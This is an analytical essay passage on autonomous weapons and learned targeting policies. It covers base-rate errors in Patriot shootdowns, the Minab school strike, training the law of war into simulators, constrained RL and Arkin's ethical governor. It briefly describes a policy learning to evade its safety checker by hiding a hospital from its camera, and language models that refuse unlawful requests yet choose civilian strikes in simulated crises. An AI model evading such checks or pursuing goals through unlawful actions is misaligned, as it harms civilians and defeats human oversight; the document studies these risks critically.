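The same arithmetic applies when a transponder does not answer. If transponders had failed on only 1% of the sorties over Iraq, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine enemy missiles. A silent track would then have been a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder far more often than an enemy. The Tornado also matched the flight profile of a missile, but the criteria were so broad that the match was only weak evidence that it was one.

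The base rate explains why an alarm over Iraq deserved much less trust than the same alarm during a heavy missile attack. It does not explain why Patriot misclassified these particular aircraft. In the Tornado's case, the causes were broad classification criteria and a broken transponder.

### What a policy learns from a simulator full of enemies

Suppose a learned policy decides whether to fire when this recogniser raises an alarm. Under the scoring in the earlier threshold example, hitting an enemy earns 10 points, hitting anyone else loses 90 and holding fire earns 0. In a simulator where half the objects are hostile, firing at every alarm earns an average of about 9 points per shot, so the policy learns to fire every time. Where only one object in a thousand is hostile, firing at every alarm loses an average of about 81 points per shot. If the policy's only input is the alarm, it cannot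 detect that the mix of objects has changed.

A larger penalty helps only if it exceeds 950 points, because below that level firing at alarms is still worthwhile in the simulator. In the real setting, firing loses points on average with any penalty above about 0.95. Any penalty between those two values would produce a policy that scored well in training and did harm in use.

The policy would also learn not to wait, even if a moment's delay would let it identify an object with certainty. In the simulator, waiting would raise the average score per alarm only from about 9.0 to 9.9, so a modest risk of being hit in the meantime would make it better to fire at once. In the real setting, waiting would avoid an average loss of 81 points. Training Patriot crews to fire early and trust the system had a similar effect on them.

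Investigators could read Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad. But in a neural network, the assumption that most contacts are hostile would be spread across thousands or millions of numbers, and nobody could find it by reading them. Testers would have to run the policy in scenarios with few enemies and count its mistakes.

A two-team simulator such as BVR Sim has no neutral aircraft, so even a million-point penalty for shooting one down would never affect training.

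### Realistic proportions, recalibration and abstaining

Training with realistic proportions is the obvious remedy, but it makes the policy slow to learn how to deal with enemies. If one contact in a thousand is hostile, the policy encounters only 500 enemies in 500,000 contacts. Designers can instead keep an even mix of hostile and harmless contacts and weight each harmless one 999 times as heavily, which favours the same decisions. The effective penalty for a wrong shot is then almost 90,000 points, so a few unlucky shots can make training unstable.

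Simulating the right kinds of harmless contact is harder than simulating the right proportion of them. Adding a thousand airliners at cruising height would correct the proportion, but it would not train the policy to handle a friendly jet with a failed transponder descending towards the battery.

No single ratio of friendly flights to missiles is right for every war, either. Iraq's nine ballistic missiles came over a month, but a stronger enemy might launch that many at once. A policy trained for 4,000 friendly flights per missile might then wait too long to fire. The Defense Science Board expected future conflicts to be more demanding than Iraq, with missile and air defence at the same time. Designers could make the expected mix an input to the policy, but commanders would have to estimate it and update it during the fighting.

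Recalibration with Elkan's formula lowers the probability attached to an alarm from 99% to 9%. With a penalty of 90, the machine fires only when that probability is above 90%, so it never fires, even when the alarm is for a real missile. That is the right decision on the evidence it has, but it leaves the defended area without protection. Only better evidence can make the weapon useful again. To justify firing, a recogniser that still caught 95% of hostile objects could wrongly flag only about 1 in 9,500 of the others, instead of 1 in 100.

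A commander might reasonably fire at a 9% chance that the target is a real missile if stopping one would prevent more than about 10.5 times the harm done by shooting down a friendly aircraft. That could be true of a missile heading for a crowded barracks, but it is much harder to argue when the missile threatens only one radar and its crew.

Recalibration also requires knowing the mix, which software could estimate from how often its own alarms go off. If 1.09% of contacts trigger an alarm, the recogniser's error rates imply that about one contact in a thousand is hostile. But if the recogniser flags 1.1% of harmless objects, not 1%, the same alarm rate is consistent with no hostile contacts. When hostile contacts are this rare, a tiny error in the test figures can exceed the hostile share the software is trying to estimate.

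The third remedy is for the machine to abstain and pass doubtful cases to a person. This works if the person has time and knows something the machine does not. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision, but they had about a minute, a symbol on a screen and poor communications. An operator with a direct link to the people tracking returning aircraft could have contributed much more to the decision. In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point to members of the US Congress: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (quoted in Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

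A second recogniser could also check the first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, an alarm from both would raise the probability from 9% to 90%. But two Patriot batteries misidentified White's jet. Recognisers that use the same software and the same kind of radar are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would raise the probability much less.

Many of the investigators' proposed remedies would make friendly aircraft easier to recognise. The Defense Science Board wanted a working IFF system and safe corridors for returning aircraft, along with new software, displays and training to give operators more control. The British recommended testing every transponder after take-off and ensuring that any failure triggers a cockpit warning. Such measures reduce the number of friendly aircraft that look hostile. That would help a learned policy as much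 as a written one, but it would not help people on the ground, who carry no transponders.

### Minab: a school in the target data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *USIR260228a* (2026), an assessment by the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars, reports that at least 157 people were killed, most of them children. Other counts range from about 150 to 175.

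The American forces were using the Maven Smart System, which *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) describes as a command-and-control and intelligence platform. Maven combines intelligence and helps people choose targets. It is not a learned engagement policy, and nobody has reported that it learned when to attack in simulated battles. Minab is relevant because of the data the attackers reportedly relied on.

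Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard in the same compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which draws on CNN's reporting. An American analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 but used a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The US military had classified the school building as part of a naval facility.

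The cause of the strike on the school and the responsibility for it are both in dispute. President Trump suggested that Iran could be to blame, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American investigation had found the United States responsible. Al Jazeera's investigators raised the possibility that the strike was deliberate.

Accounts also differ on the role of AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame the people who built the target lists, and it describes the error as one that AI would be unlikely to make. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who listed the causes as outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) summarises that report,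 but its headline overstates the role of AI, which was one of several causes listed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts of AI's role are partly compatible. It may be that people left a wrong entry in the database, software recommended the site because of it, and other people approved the recommendation without checking. But O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the explanation rests mainly on unnamed officials and leaks.

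If the reports are right, this error differs from the one in the recogniser example, where the recogniser assessed each object anew, with known chances of a mistake. A database entry can stay in use for years without anyone rechecking it. If 2% of listed sites changed their use each year and nobody corrected the entries, about 18% of the entries would be wrong after ten years. A more accurate missile would not fix this, because it would still be aimed at the wrong building.

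The pace of the war made even rare errors likely to cause deaths. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If one entry in a thousand were wrong, they would have struck a wrong target on the first day and 13 within the month.

A learned policy could easily come to rely too heavily on such a list. The simulator creates both the world and the list of targets, so the list is always correct unless a designer deliberately adds errors. Suppose the policy can either attack a listed site at once or request a new image first, with the same scoring as before but a small penalty for each request. If 2% of the entries are wrong, attacking at once scores an average of 8 points. Checking first scores an average of 9.8 minus the penalty, so checking is better if the penalty is less than 1.8 points. If no entry in the simulator is ever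 wrong, attacking at once scores 10 and checking first scores 10 minus the penalty, so the policy learns never to check, however small the penalty is.

Designers could add outdated entries to the training, much as domain randomisation varies an aircraft's mass or drag. They would need to know how often real entries are wrong and which signs reveal a change, such as a new fence or a separate entrance. Armed forces can learn this only by investigating their own strikes. Larry Lewis, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot in 2003 and later advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides.

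## Two encounters in Afghanistan: can the rules of war be put into the training?

Putting the law of war into the training is the obvious way to fix a score that leaves out civilians, surrender and restraint, but decisions in Afghanistan described by two former US Army Rangers show why this is difficult. In one, soldiers spared a child whom the law, as one of them reads it, allowed them to shoot. In the other, a platoon leader authorised fire on the wrong place despite having good information and experienced troops.

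### A child scouting for the enemy

In *Army of None*, a talk about his book of the same name, Scharre (2018) recalls watching for Taliban fighters from a mountaintop near the Pakistani border. A girl of five or six came out of a nearby village with a couple of goats and walked in a long loop around the soldiers, looking at them. They heard a radio chirp and later realised that she was reporting on them. Soon after she left, Taliban fighters arrived and a gunfight began. Burt (2018), in a review of the book for Drone Wars UK, dates the encounter to 2004.

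The team later discussed what to do in a similar situation. They considered catching the person and searching for a radio, but nobody suggested shooting. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed them to shoot the girl, because it sets no minimum age for combatants and she was taking part in the fighting by scouting. He still thinks it would have been wrong, and he concludes that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed her.

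That conclusion goes further than the law, which even on his reading permitted an attack but did not require one. The machine's choice would therefore depend on its score. Suppose a simulator reproduces the scene, gives 10 points for each combatant killed and takes away 30 for each soldier lost. If the software counts the scout as a combatant, shooting her earns 10 points regardless of her age and may also prevent the gunfight. Sparing her earns nothing and puts soldiers at risk.

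A machine could not easily learn the missing rule by imitating the soldiers. A recording of that morning would show only that they did not shoot. A reward function inferred from it might protect children, treat scouts as harmless, or penalize the noise of a shot. Determining which explanation was right would take many recordings with scouts of different ages, and few such recordings can exist.

### Three sources that agreed

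In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. The platoon had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-powered scopes reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

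Ramos accepts that software might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions. But he says AI "computes; it does not judge," and he thinks it would be a mistake to let a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians and try to deceive.

The story does not prove Ramos's conclusion. Human judgement failed even though the platoon had air support, working radios and elite soldiers, so a supporter of autonomous weapons could use the same story to argue the opposite. Ramos's conclusion depends on a separate argument, that close combat is too chaotic for software that compares its inputs with learned patterns.

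### What a simulator would have to contain

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its basic principles as binding. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study of language models in simulated conflicts, sets out three of these principles: distinction, proportionality and precaution. Another rule protects people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

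Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. A simulator can score it by checking which figures its software labels as civilians, but making those figures behave like real people is hard. Scharre often saw armed men in the Afghan mountains who were not Taliban and carried guns to protect themselves from bandits. If every armed man in a simulator is a fighter, a policy that shoots all armed men will get a perfect score. Ramos gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A programmer would have to write all four behaviours, including the small differences soldiers use to tell them apart, which the soldiers may be unable to describe.

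Recognising an object's type is not enough to establish that it is a lawful target. Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones trained to target fuel canisters. One drone went off course near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. To teach a policy the difference, a simulator would need to include both army and civilian fuel, and some evidence the policy could use to tell them apart.

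The rule on surrender and wounds covers anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. As Scharre explains, a wounded soldier who keeps fighting is still a lawful target, but an unconscious one is not. Many combat games have no such state. In StarCraft, for example, a unit fights at full strength until its health runs out, so a badly damaged enemy is just easier to kill. To teach this rule, a simulator would have to include people who are alive but unable to fight, and subtract points for shooting them.

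Surrender also requires a signal both sides understand. Scharre points out that if a machine always holds fire when it sees a white cloth, an enemy can wave one and keep advancing. Self-play could make this worse, because simulated opponents will learn to wave the cloth and then attack if doing so stops the machine's fire and carries no penalty. Once most surrenders are false, the machine may score better by ignoring them all, including the genuine ones. To prevent this, the designer could penalise the opponents for false surrenders, which the law also forbids, or write their behaviour by hand.

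Precaution requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to avoid or minimise civilian harm. Scoring precaution means comparing the attack with its alternatives. Suppose bombing a depot at noon would kill four civilians on average and bombing it at midnight would kill one, with the same chance of success. The noon attack could lose points for the three avoidable deaths. A simulator suits this comparison because it can replay the same situation with each option, but it can compare only the options that its designer included. A policy that can only fire or hold fire will never learn to catch a scout and search for a radio, as Scharre's team considered doing.

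Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm expected from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Because the rule concerns expectations, an attack that a commander reasonably expected to harm nobody does not become disproportionate because a family was hiding in the cellar, and an attack expected to kill 20 civilians for a trivial gain is still unlawful if the house turns out to be empty. A score based on deaths counted afterwards would be wrong in both cases. Toubman's method of scoring a missile shot by its probability of a kill offers a partial solution, since a simulator can also estimate expected harm.

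The military advantage also needs a number. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) calculates a proportionality score for a simulated operation that could cut hospital data links and disrupt controls on shipping. An operator and an AI assistant assess the operation together. The score stayed slightly positive, which the study treats as a lawful balance, but the balance was fragile when uncertainty was high. The researchers had to choose the inputs, including starting values of 0.50 for the operator and 0.40 for the AI.

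### Penalties and limits on expected harm

The simplest way to train a rule into a policy is to penalise breaking it, which sets an exchange rate between civilian deaths and military gains. Constrained training seems to avoid this. The designer sets a limit on harm, and the algorithm maximises the reward within it:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected total reward per episode, J_C is the expected total harm and d is the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a common way to solve the problem, which is to maximise

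J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

while raising λ (lambda) whenever average harm is above the limit. Since λ is a penalty per unit of harm, the exchange rate is still there, but the algorithm sets it and the designer may never look at it.

The rate depends on what the simulator contains. Suppose each mission includes 30 people. Ten have a 99% probability of being combatants, ten have 90% and ten have 50%. The machine earns a point for each combatant it kills, under a limit of 1.1 expected civilian deaths per mission. It attacks the first two groups, with 0.1 and 1.0 expected civilian deaths, and leaves the third group alone. Now suppose each mission includes only two people, both with a 50% probability. Attacking both causes one expected civilian death, which is within the limit, so the machine attacks them. The algorithm will use up the limit if doing so earns more points.

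A limit on average harm also allows very harmful episodes, although the law applies to each attack. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that causes no harm in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 units of harm in each of the other ten. Its average is 10, well below a limit of 25. They tested five standard algorithms on simulated robots that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and measured the average harm in the worst 10% of episodes. The table shows the results for one of their three navigation tasks, with a limit of 25.

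| Algorithm | Task score | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Four of the five methods exceeded even the average limit. CPO kept to it but achieved only about a ninth of the best task score, and its worst episodes still exceeded five times the limit. Across the three tasks, the worst 10% of episodes reached between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

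Stricter constraints failed where hazards were dense, because the task score collapsed before the worst episodes came within the limit. But several methods worked on simulated running robots with a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control is possible when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and successful. If the same is true of weapons, limits on harm would be easier to learn on the open sea than in a crowded city, where they matter most.

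A system trained under a limit can also violate that limit during training, while λ is still adjusting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore warns against confusing such methods with a hard safety filter, which checks every action.

### A checker between the policy and the weapon

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, led the design of a filter of this kind, the ethical governor. It checks each proposed attack against two sets of written conditions, prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and include a ban on attacking cultural property. The obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, come from the rules of engagement. An attack may go ahead only if an obligation requires it and it violates no prohibition. If an attack passes this check, the governor searches for the weapon and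 release point that would do the least harm to others, and blocks the attack if that harm is still too great relative to the target's importance.

Even if no prohibition protected the girl in Scharre's story, this governor would have blocked the shot unless an order obliged the machine to attack scouts. So designers can build in more restraint than the law requires, as long as they know in which situations they want it.

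In 2009 Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone that tried to attack every enemy it had identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack after finding a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

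The governor used a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage to determine whether that harm was acceptable. The table permitted no collateral damage at the lowest level of necessity and any amount at the highest. The team described these values as hypothetical. In a real system, the people who filled in the table would make the proportionality judgement in advance, without knowing about the taxi.

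The demonstrations showed that the software applied its rules as written. They did not test whether it could recognise a funeral or a hospital, because the design assumes accurate recognition is achievable. If the drone mistook a school bus for part of the convoy, the governor would apply its rules as if the bus belonged to the convoy.

A policy trained without a checker will keep proposing attacks that the checker later blocks. Including the checker in training may teach the policy to avoid triggering it, as Langlois and Everitt's results on overridden actions suggest. For example, the policy might approach from a direction where its camera cannot see the hospital. The checker would then need its own sensors or map to locate the hospital.

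*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a broader system in which the rules of engagement and the commander's intent would be written as clauses that a legal officer reviews and machines then execute. Some types of attack would have to pass the separate legal checks of several designated officers, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. The proposal leaves its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

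### Giving a learned agent its doctrine

Soldiers receive much of their guidance in words, and researchers have tried guiding learned agents the same way. In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, a study from Airbus and the German armed forces, Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to command companies in simulated ground battles. An operator can tell the agent to attack as quickly as possible or to minimize its own losses, and the same policy moves the companies differently depending on the instruction. Training with three such priorities was slower at first than training with one but gave better results later.

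The study did not test any rule from the law of war, but its method shows what such a test would require. The agent did not understand the instructions at the start. The designers wrote a separate reward for each priority, and the agent learned to connect each text with the behaviour its reward favoured. An instruction to "respect proportionality" would therefore do nothing until somebody had written a reward for proportionality. The agent also issued its orders in a vocabulary of 22 tokens, which included "attack", "own_entity" and "enemy_entity" but had no token for a civilian or a surrender.

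US Army researchers tested whether doctrine helps agents learn to fight. In *Utility of Doctrine with Multi-agent RL for Military Engagements*, Basak, Zaroukian and colleagues (2021) set up StarCraft battles with eight marines on each side and built in a flanking manoeuvre from an army manual. They trained ten models with each method. Without doctrine, the models won 70% of their battles on average. Models that started in two separate groups, as the manoeuvre requires, won 91%, or 100% in a version where the enemy became aware of both groups at once. Models that also followed a scripted approach won 92.5%.

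Three of the ten models trained without doctrine had learned to do nothing. They had the lowest casualties of all, so a score based only on their own side's losses would have ranked them first, even though they won no more than a fifth of their battles.

These results are weak evidence that an agent would learn to obey the law. A flanking manoeuvre helps the agent win, so a reward for winning encourages it. The law of war often forbids actions that would help the agent win, such as bombing a convoy next to a hospital. An agent rewarded for winning therefore has an incentive to abandon a rule that makes it win less often.

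Unlike these agents, large language models already have some knowledge of legal terms. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi and colleagues in which eight models received 322 requests designed to elicit help with violating the law of war, such as advice on how to target civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused more than 98%.

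Yet GPT-4o did choose civilian targets in Drinkall's experiment. It and two other models each played countries in 30 simulated crises, choosing from 30 possible actions. All three ordered strikes on civilian objects. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The strikes became more harmful as the crises continued, and the average expected number of civilian deaths rose from 16.5 to 27.7. Newer models have replaced these three, but GPT-4o's results show that a model can refuse an openly unlawful request and still choose unlawful actions while pursuing a goal.

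### Why a machine might do better than a frightened soldier

Supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with real soldiers, who get tired, panic and sometimes commit crimes. *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, who said of military robots in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." Arkin's research is based on the idea that autonomous systems could behave more ethically in battle than humans.

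The best argument for this is that a machine can wait without risking a soldier's life. Scharre describes a stranger approaching a soldier in an alley, who may want to ask a question or may be wearing a suicide vest. Suppose the chance of a vest is 10%. Shooting at once has a 90% chance of killing an innocent person, and waiting has a 10% chance of getting the soldier killed. If both lives count equally, the soldier should wait. But fear may make the danger feel like 60%, and then shooting seems right. A robot alone in the alley could wait until the stranger's intention was clear, because a bomb would destroy only equipment.

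This advantage depends on how the designer scores the loss of the machine. If the penalty for losing it is ten times the penalty for killing an innocent person, waiting loses 1 point on average for every 0.9 that shooting loses, so the machine learns to shoot. A designer might choose such a penalty to protect expensive equipment, such as the $20 million uncrewed US Navy ship that Scharre mentions. The advantage also shrinks if soldiers are standing next to the robot, since waiting then puts their lives at risk.

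Machines might also catch mistakes that people often make. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) draws on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. In one, a pilot connected a threat with the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. Ramos's platoon may have made a similar mistake. Software could compare a threat's reported position with where a weapon is aimed, but it could then warn a person instead of deciding by itself, so this evidence supports better tools for soldiers at least as strongly as it supports autonomous weapons.

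Critics reply that machines cannot reliably distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones, which *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls their core objection. The difficulty depends largely on where the weapon operates. Scharre notes that a large metal object underwater is a military submarine, not a hospital, although it may be a friendly submarine. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and says that objects in the sky are straightforward to tell apart. The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 are evidence against that last claim.

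The claim that machines would comply better than soldiers is still a prediction. Neither the governor's demonstrations nor the doctrine experiments compared the two. A fair test would give both the same recordings of real encounters and the same time to decide, then count the innocent people each chose to shoot and the attackers each missed.

### Why proportionality resists a numerical limit

Perfect recognition would still leave the question of how many civilian deaths an attack can justify. A designer could try to express the answer as a condition on each attack:

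E[H | s, a] ≤ k × A(s, a)

H is the harm to civilians, A is the military advantage expected from action a in situation s, and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. This limit is better than a fixed one because it allows more harm only when the advantage is greater. A good simulator might estimate H, but A and k require judgements it cannot supply.

The advantage depends on events far from the target. Destroying a bridge may be decisive if an enemy division is about to cross it, and almost worthless if the division has turned back. A commander may have learned this an hour ago, while the machine still has the value somebody entered before the mission. There is no common unit for a delayed division and a dead child, so two reasonable commanders could choose different values of k, and neither could prove the other wrong by measurement.

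Armed forces do use numbers for civilian harm, but to decide who must approve a strike, not whether it is lawful. Drinkall, drawing on work by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, reports that a strike in Iraq in 2003 needed special approval if it was expected to kill 30 civilians. The reported figure for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was 35. Above such a threshold, the decision could go as high as the Secretary of Defense or the president. Whoever made the decision still had to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage. A strike expected to kill five civilians could be unlawful if it would destroy only one truck, and a strike expected to kill 40 could be lawful if it would stop a much larger massacre.

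The law also places this judgement on people. Drinkall quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law". After the mistaken shooting in 2009, Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. A policy cannot take responsibility, and *Warfare* describes the concern that this accountability gap could encourage lawlessness. Someone could hold the person who set k responsible, but that person may have chosen it months earlier, before anyone had foreseen the attack.

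Supporters of limits can reasonably reply that a machine need not calculate proportionality if its limit is much stricter than the law. It could attack only when the expected harm to civilians is practically zero, and leave every other case to a person. That could work against submarines or missiles over open water. In a city, an enemy could protect himself by staying near civilians, and commanders would then be tempted to raise the limit. Once they did, they would again have to decide how much harm to civilians each target was worth.

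Even a limit of zero civilian harm would not have protected the girl on the mountain, because by Scharre's reading she was a combatant.

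## Armed drones and boats in 2026: what is learned and what people still decide

In January 2026, a small drone over a test range in Sweden found several objects, ranked one vehicle as the most valuable and bombed it. Nobody chose the target during the flight, so the drone would probably count as an autonomous weapon system under the US definition. The drone had learned to recognise vehicles, but it had not learned from simulated fights which ones to attack. It ranked them with a formula that people had written.

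No public evidence shows that any weapon in service decides to attack using software trained with reinforcement learning. But makers disclose so little about their software that such a weapon could exist without the public knowing.

### A Swedish drone that ranked its targets

The software came from Scaleout Systems, which began at Uppsala University in 2018. According to the company's home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, the test was part of a winter demonstration by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar report, identifies the target as an armoured engineering vehicle. Unlike Israel's older Harpy, which searches for radar signals, the Swedish drone used camera images and had to choose between different kinds of vehicle.

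According to Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a neural network labels the vehicles in each camera image and attaches a confidence to each label. Scaleout describes only this step as trained. The supported types were missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, so the engineering vehicle may have stood in for one of them. Other software estimates where each vehicle is and ranks the vehicles with a weighted formula. The drone then pursues the top-ranked vehicle. If it loses sight of the target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

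The company does not give the formula, but a hypothetical one shows how much it matters. Suppose the score is a weighted average of a vehicle's military value and the network's confidence in its label, both between 0 and 1. A launcher has a value of 1, and the network labels it with 55% confidence. A command vehicle has a value of 0.7, and the network labels it with 95% confidence.

| Weight on value | Weight on confidence | Launcher's score | Command vehicle's score |
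|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.865 | 0.775 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

With the first pair of weights, the drone pursues a vehicle that, by the network's estimate, has a 45% chance of being something else. Whoever sets the weights decides whether to accept that risk. A ranking, like the textbook assignment formula, needs a separate rule for holding fire, because some object always ranks first, even if it is a bus that the network has mislabelled as a launcher. Scaleout mentions a confidence threshold for resuming a pursuit, but no check for people near the target.

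Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes a Scaleout demonstration in which the screen showed an identification probability of 89% and the drone fired automatically. In the earlier threshold example, where a correct attack earned 10 points, attacking at 89% makes sense only if a wrong attack loses fewer than about 81 points. The 89% also refers only to the type of vehicle, so it would be the same if the crew had abandoned the vehicle or civilians were standing beside it.

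### What people had fixed beforehand

The headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) stated that the drones "require no human input and zero external comms". But according to InternetUA, people defined the mission and its parameters, pressed the start button, and kept a pilot on standby and a radio connection open throughout. Scaleout, however, describes a mission with no network connection. Both accounts could be accurate if the test team kept the radio link for safety and the drone's software did not rely on it.

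*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that the drone also relied on a map drawn by people. Such a map may be the most important safeguard, because its boundary determines which vehicles the drone can encounter. With the recogniser from the Patriot example, about 99% of alarms would be correct in an area with ten military vehicles and ten others, but only 16% in an area with ten military vehicles and 5,000 others. Whoever draws the boundary therefore sets the base rate, though traffic can change it after the drone takes off.

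Scaleout reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres, and that heavy fog made it harder for the software to recognise them. It does not give the number of runs or the rate of wrong identifications, or mention any civilian vehicles on the range. According to InternetUA, BAE's press release about the three-day event left out the strike. The test is good evidence that the whole sequence can work, but it provides almost no information about how often the drone would choose the wrong vehicle.

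Scaleout claims on its home page that its software enabled drones to "learn and operate" in the Arctic. The learning it describes there and elsewhere is learning to recognize objects. Scaleout expects camouflage and new vehicle types to make a fixed network less accurate, so military units would retrain it on their own images and share the changes to the network but not the images. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that Scaleout and a partner, AI Verse, also plan to train with synthetic images.

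Retraining the recogniser can still change which target the drone attacks, even if nobody changes the ranking formula. In the first row of the table, if retraining lowered the network's confidence in the launcher from 55% to 20%, the launcher's score would fall to 0.76 and the drone would attack the command vehicle instead.

### A boat that waited for permission

*BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (Bahtic, 2026) reported in November on a trial in which BAE Systems left the decision to fire with a person. The company's Nautomate software controlled a 14-metre fast boat. In the first scenario, the boat patrolled an area, identified a simulated threat vessel by itself and chased it. In the second, a human operator identified the threat and authorised the attack. The software then aimed and fired a remotely operated weapon from about a kilometre away, with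 permission to shoot only at the designated target.

BAE said the system scored direct hits at that distance and used less ammunition than a former Royal Marine operating the weapon by hand, who had to approach to about 500 metres for comparable results. This was the company's own comparison, with one marksman, and Bahtic does not say how many shots were fired. The machine may well be the better shot, but the trial measured only aiming and did not test whether the machine could replace the operator who identified the threat.

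A longer firing range could make it easier or harder for the operator to identify a boat. A boat approaching at 60 knots, the top speed of the one BAE used, covers 500 metres in about 16 seconds. An operator who can hit it at a kilometre could use those seconds to get a clearer view and still fire at 500 metres. But an operator who fires as soon as the boat comes within range loses those seconds and has to identify it from twice as far away.

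### One operator for several drones

American trials have mostly kept a person in charge of the attack while giving that person more weapons to control. The drone software company Auterion (2026) reports that in a live-fire test in Florida in January, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the attacks, while the software handled navigation, coordination and the final approach.

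The US Army's *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats* describes a similar division of labour in the use of Hunt-Kill-Return drones. A platoon leader used planning software to match drones with threats, entering the types of high-value target, the areas of engagement, the probability of a kill and the ammunition to be used. The soldier was supplying inputs close to those of the weapon-assignment formula. Machine learning has a different role in Army research. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) reports that Army researchers want to put target recognition on small drones so that squads can detect targets faster.

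An operator who oversees more drones may give each decision less attention. Janes reports a test in August 2025 in which one person oversaw ten drones running software from the company MARSS. A MARSS manager expected at least some missions to need no operator until, for example, a drone found a target. Suppose checking a target properly takes 30 seconds. If all ten drones find one in the same minute, the operator needs five minutes to check them all. Answering every drone within that minute leaves six seconds for each, which may be too short to notice a mistake.

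### Final guidance in Ukraine

The same manager told Janes that Ukraine still generally needed one operator or pilot per drone and was short of pilots. Automatic final guidance makes the pilot's job easier. The operator selects a target on a screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Operation Spiderweb used a similar arrangement.

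The tracking software may well be learned, but it follows a target that a human operator has already chosen. The operator may be unable to reverse that choice. If jamming cuts the link ten seconds before impact and a bus then stops beside the target, the operator cannot call off the attack.

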